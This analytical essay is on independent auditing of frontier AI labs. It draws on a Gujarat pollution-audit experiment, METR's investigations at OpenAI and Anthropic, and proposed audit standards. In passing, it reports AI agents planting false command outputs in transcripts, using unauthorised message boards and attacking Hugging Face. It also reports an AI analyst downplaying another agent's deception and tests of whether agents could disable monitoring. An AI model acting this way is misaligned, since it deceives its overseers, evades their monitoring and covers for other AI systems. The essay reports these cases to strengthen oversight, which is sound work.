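Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported readings they had not taken. This happened despite seemingly strict rules, which limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

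Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system for two years.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Unannounced back-checks of 20% of readings |
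| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

In a back-check, staff from an independent engineering college measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

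The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants in the usual system, without telling the auditors, to see how honest that system was. Auditors there reported readings that clustered just under the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. The reform made a false report of compliance 23 percentage points less likely. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

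Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and her colleagues point out that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform produced the results, because the treated plants got all of it as a package. Non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The reform also did nothing about plants that avoided the system by filing no audit. About three in ten did so, with no significant difference between treated and untreated plants.

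### What carries over to AI labs

Labs that choose their own auditors create the same conflict of interest. A regulator could charge every large lab a fee, pay auditors a fixed rate from the pool and assign them itself. A second team could then repeat each of an auditor's checks with a 20% probability. If the auditor had wrongly approved five of Larkfield's claims, the second team would catch at least one of the errors 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Better detection is worth the money because, when Larkfield was tempted to skip its promised tests, doubling the chance of detection deterred it far more than making the fine ten times as large.

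Other parts of the Gujarat reform would be harder to copy, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. In Gujarat, a back-checker could measure the same pollutant with the same equipment and compare the reading with a legal limit. No such limit exists for "robust" monitoring at a lab, so two honest auditors can disagree about whether a lab has it. Back-checks would work well for test results and logs. For judgements about private reasoning, a second auditor could read the same memos without seeing the first auditor's conclusions, and a regulator could then compare both sets of conclusions.

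The Gujarat experiment had between 34 and 42 audit firms, but few groups understand frontier models well enough to audit the companies that build them, so random assignment would often mean choosing between two or three groups. The Gujarat regulator could also shut a plant down. If nobody punishes a lab for bad audit results, an honest auditor may make the report more accurate without changing what the lab does.

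Secrecy is also a bigger problem, because an auditor who reads a lab's code may learn far more that a competitor would pay for than an inspector who measures a chimney. Outside auditors can also be hacked. In August 2026, METR disclosed that it had had two security incidents that year, though it believed nobody had reached sensitive information. Labs therefore have a legitimate reason to limit access, but the same limits can protect them from embarrassment.

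### What METR could see at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, METR did two projects at OpenAI with staff from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. It investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, and it tested how well OpenAI monitored the AI agents it uses internally.

| | Hugging Face investigation, published in August | Monitoring exercise, published in October |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Three | Two |
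| Time | Six days at OpenAI | Three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August |
| Access | About 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and conversations with staff | Internal code, documents and monitor settings, and interviews with about a dozen staff |
| Left out | OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs | Changes to the monitoring that were still in progress |
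| Output | A public report | A 61-page report for OpenAI and a public post |

The terms of the first investigation limited it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all the data covered 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, noted in a summary of the work that OpenAI has said agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did in that week, but a court can't use it to determine whether OpenAI missed earlier signs or ignored them, a question California's suit leaves open.

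Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the investigators could not query the model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. With so little time, the investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read transcripts. One of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, had accounted for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. The investigators caught and reported at least one case in which an AI analyst played down an agent's plainly deceptive act. An auditor who has to use the client's tools should check some of the results with other tools or by hand.

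OpenAI cooperated more willingly than some of its critics suggest. It had planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice when the first set of data was inadequate. It also gave them its models' raw reasoning, which labs usually guard closely.

The October exercise had much deeper access. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) set out to estimate how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could in principle switch the monitoring off. They found several weaknesses. Their work bears on a public commitment, because OpenAI had told outsiders that it monitored its models, and access to the code let Rein and Kaufman check what that meant in practice. They examined only the system in place on or before 21 July, so the results don't show how well the expanded system works. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and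 Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR described the exercise as a pilot of deep access, not an attempt at full public transparency.

Neither exercise was an audit of reasoning. METR did not try to check whether executives' memos matched what OpenAI told the public about monitoring, and nobody should cite its work as if it had.

### Who may publish

A lab can reasonably ask an auditor to leave out details that would help an attacker or a competitor. But the lab may also remove whatever makes it look bad.

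METR deals with this by publishing a statement about redactions. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cases it points out. Readers still have to trust METR, but not OpenAI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on similar terms. Each company received a private report and could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says none had editorial control.

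One LessWrong commenter thought that OpenAI had broad editorial control over the August report, since it could redact text and need not invite METR back. METR took no payment for the work, although OpenAI covered about $400,000 worth of model use. That is a small sum for an organization that had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. METR depends on OpenAI more for access than for money, since it can't do this work at all if OpenAI stops letting it in. METR did publish unwelcome findings about OpenAI in October, which is some evidence that this dependence hasn't silenced it.

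Whether a redaction is acceptable depends on what the report is for. Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had left out of its GPT-5 evaluation, including details of the assurance checklist. He thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a public document that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". If a regulator plans to rely on an audit, the terms should be stricter. The auditor could send the regulator the full text, and someone other than the lab could settle disputes about what to remove from the public version.

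### Reviewers that Anthropic appoints

Anthropic chooses the outsiders who review its risk reports. In October 2025, METR reviewed the first such report, a pilot on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions and answered requests for more evidence. METR (2025) judged the redactions "justified on balance" and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

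In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical than the earlier review, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In May, METR published its original review together with an updated one and an appendix on the differences. It said it expected Anthropic to make the anticipated changes to the public report, and promised a further review if the revision materially affected its opinion. Publishing both versions was a good decision, because readers can see how METR's view changed after it heard from Anthropic.

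This shows that a reviewer chosen by a lab can still publish a bad finding about it. But METR has donors, a reputation and a policy of not taking payment for such work. A commercial firm that hoped Anthropic would hire it again would be in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat. One alternative is to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the reviewer. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Trust had the right to request an external review of Anthropic's August report but had not yet used it.

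### What follows a bad finding

After the October exercise, OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that METR had not evaluated that claim. OpenAI may well have fixed them, but outsiders again have to rely on its word, which was the problem the exercise was supposed to solve.

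An audit contract can prevent this by requiring a second visit. The lab would agree to a repair deadline for each serious finding, and the auditor would return to test the repair. If the repair failed or the lab missed the deadline, the auditor would tell the board and the regulator. A finding that the lab gave a false explanation of its reasoning needs a different remedy. The lab would have to correct its public account in the same place it gave the original.

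Labs also shouldn't be able to avoid a bad finding by not commissioning an audit. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents in which agents misbehave. Independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A regulator could also require an outside investigation of any incident above a certain severity, so that the lab couldn't choose when it is investigated.

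### The White House Accord and the proposed audit levels

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the US government that they will hire auditors. The accord they signed at the White House in September 2026 had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the dates that the companies and the government have since agreed on.

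By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. By that date it will also "aim to" convene an independent board committee to review compliance, which is a weaker commitment than the others.

The accord is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the commitments that Stan lists gives anyone a right to publish the findings. Each company also seems free to choose its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a friendly firm to look at one minor control. Announcing an auditor will be enough to mark the promise as kept, so journalists should then ask each company for the audit's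 scope, fee, publication terms and end date.

A common scale would make such announcements easier to compare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1, the lowest, involves time-limited audits of a system, and AAL-4 involves continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AAL-1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, while AAL-4 would be good enough to support an international treaty.

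*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general, which is a modest standard if labs already roughly meet it. Its definition of an audit is more ambitious, because auditors would examine how a company uses its models internally and how it makes decisions about safety, as well as the products it sells. An ordinary audit would then cover private reasoning.

Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Its funders include a company that insures AI and would benefit from a market in audits, as well as employees of leading AI companies. Brundage said those employees "know where the bodies are buried".

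### Why audits depend on people inside

An auditor at an AI lab needs staff to tell her what to ask about, unlike the back-checkers in Gujarat, who could measure a plant's pollution without its staff's help. For example, two OpenAI employees emailed executives warnings about monitoring, but an outsider would need someone to tell her those emails existed. Staff also know which test the lab quietly dropped, and which meeting settled a question before the official one.

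Labs can use contracts to keep such people quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that contained such provisions and had his signature. So he had the chance to know about them, though executives do sign papers they haven't read.

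Within days OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. It told former employees it would not cancel their shares and released them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return. The contracts had been in use for years by then, so anyone studying OpenAI's earlier record should remember that some former employees had a large financial reason to stay silent. An auditor should ask for a lab's exit agreements on the first day and interview former employees after the lab has released them in writing.

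California's SB 53 now forbids large developers from punishing employees who work on the most serious safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers who can investigate. Contracts can't override this protection, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety isn't covered and would have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

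The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover a failure to respond to a substantial danger even if no law had been broken. Like SB 53, it concentrates on reports to the government and to managers, and neither was written for a researcher who talks to an outside auditor.

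### The dismissal of three safety researchers

That omission became important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

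The researchers disagree. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

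Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a real confidentiality rule while trying to help an auditor, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke. To judge the case, an investigator would need the text of the policy, the messages to METR, any instructions the researchers had about that work, and records of how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule. Internal messages about the decision would be the best evidence of the company's reasons.

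The dismissals didn't stop METR from publishing its findings on OpenAI's monitoring two weeks later, but they could affect the next audit, whoever is right about this case. The researchers warned in their letter that OpenAI's statements about the case, inside and outside the company, were discouraging people from disagreeing openly about safety. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell an auditor will probably say less.

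Labs could reduce this risk without much effort. Before an audit, the lab and the auditor could agree in writing on what staff may share and through which channel, and the lab could promise not to punish anyone for an honest mistake made when using that channel. The auditor should also be able to meet employees without a manager present. A legislature could add officially appointed auditors to the list of people employees can safely report to.

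### How audits fail

An audit with a narrow scope can be accurate and still mislead. Readers can detect this by comparing its terms of reference with the claim the lab uses it to support. If OpenAI cited the August investigation as proof that its safeguards now work, anyone who had read the terms would know that the investigation excluded safeguards. The dates matter too, since an audit of one week in July can't support a claim about the whole year.

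When the client chooses and pays the auditor, signs that results have been shaded are easier to see across many audits than in one. Warning signs include a fee too low to cover the cost of the work (as in Gujarat), a lab that changes auditors after a bad report, and results that cluster just inside a limit. METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic's AI-driven speed-up is just under the threshold of 2. That isn't evidence of shading on its own, especially since an outsider calculated it, but ten such figures from ten paid audits would be hard to explain innocently.

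Labs can hold findings back by delaying publication or by redacting too much. The first sign is often a report with no redaction statement, and the next is a long gap between the end of the audit and the report's publication. Auditors can make it harder to withhold findings by publishing the number of serious ones when they finish, even if the details have to stay secret. If they counted nine and the public report described only four, readers would know that five had been left out.

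Staged records are the hardest failure to detect, particularly in an audit of reasoning. An auditor should be suspicious of minutes that record no disagreement about a contentious release, and of memos created or edited shortly before she arrived. She can check both against routine records. If executives say they debated a release for a week, their calendars should show when they met.

At an AI lab, the models may tamper with the records too. In the Hugging Face investigation, more than 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false outputs that agents had planted by pretending to run one command while running another. Greenblatt and his colleagues found the cases they saw easy to spot, and they found no sign that the agents had altered the original logs for that week. But an auditor can no longer assume that a log is accurate because no person had a reason to falsify it. She should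 get her copy from a system that the lab's agents can't write to.
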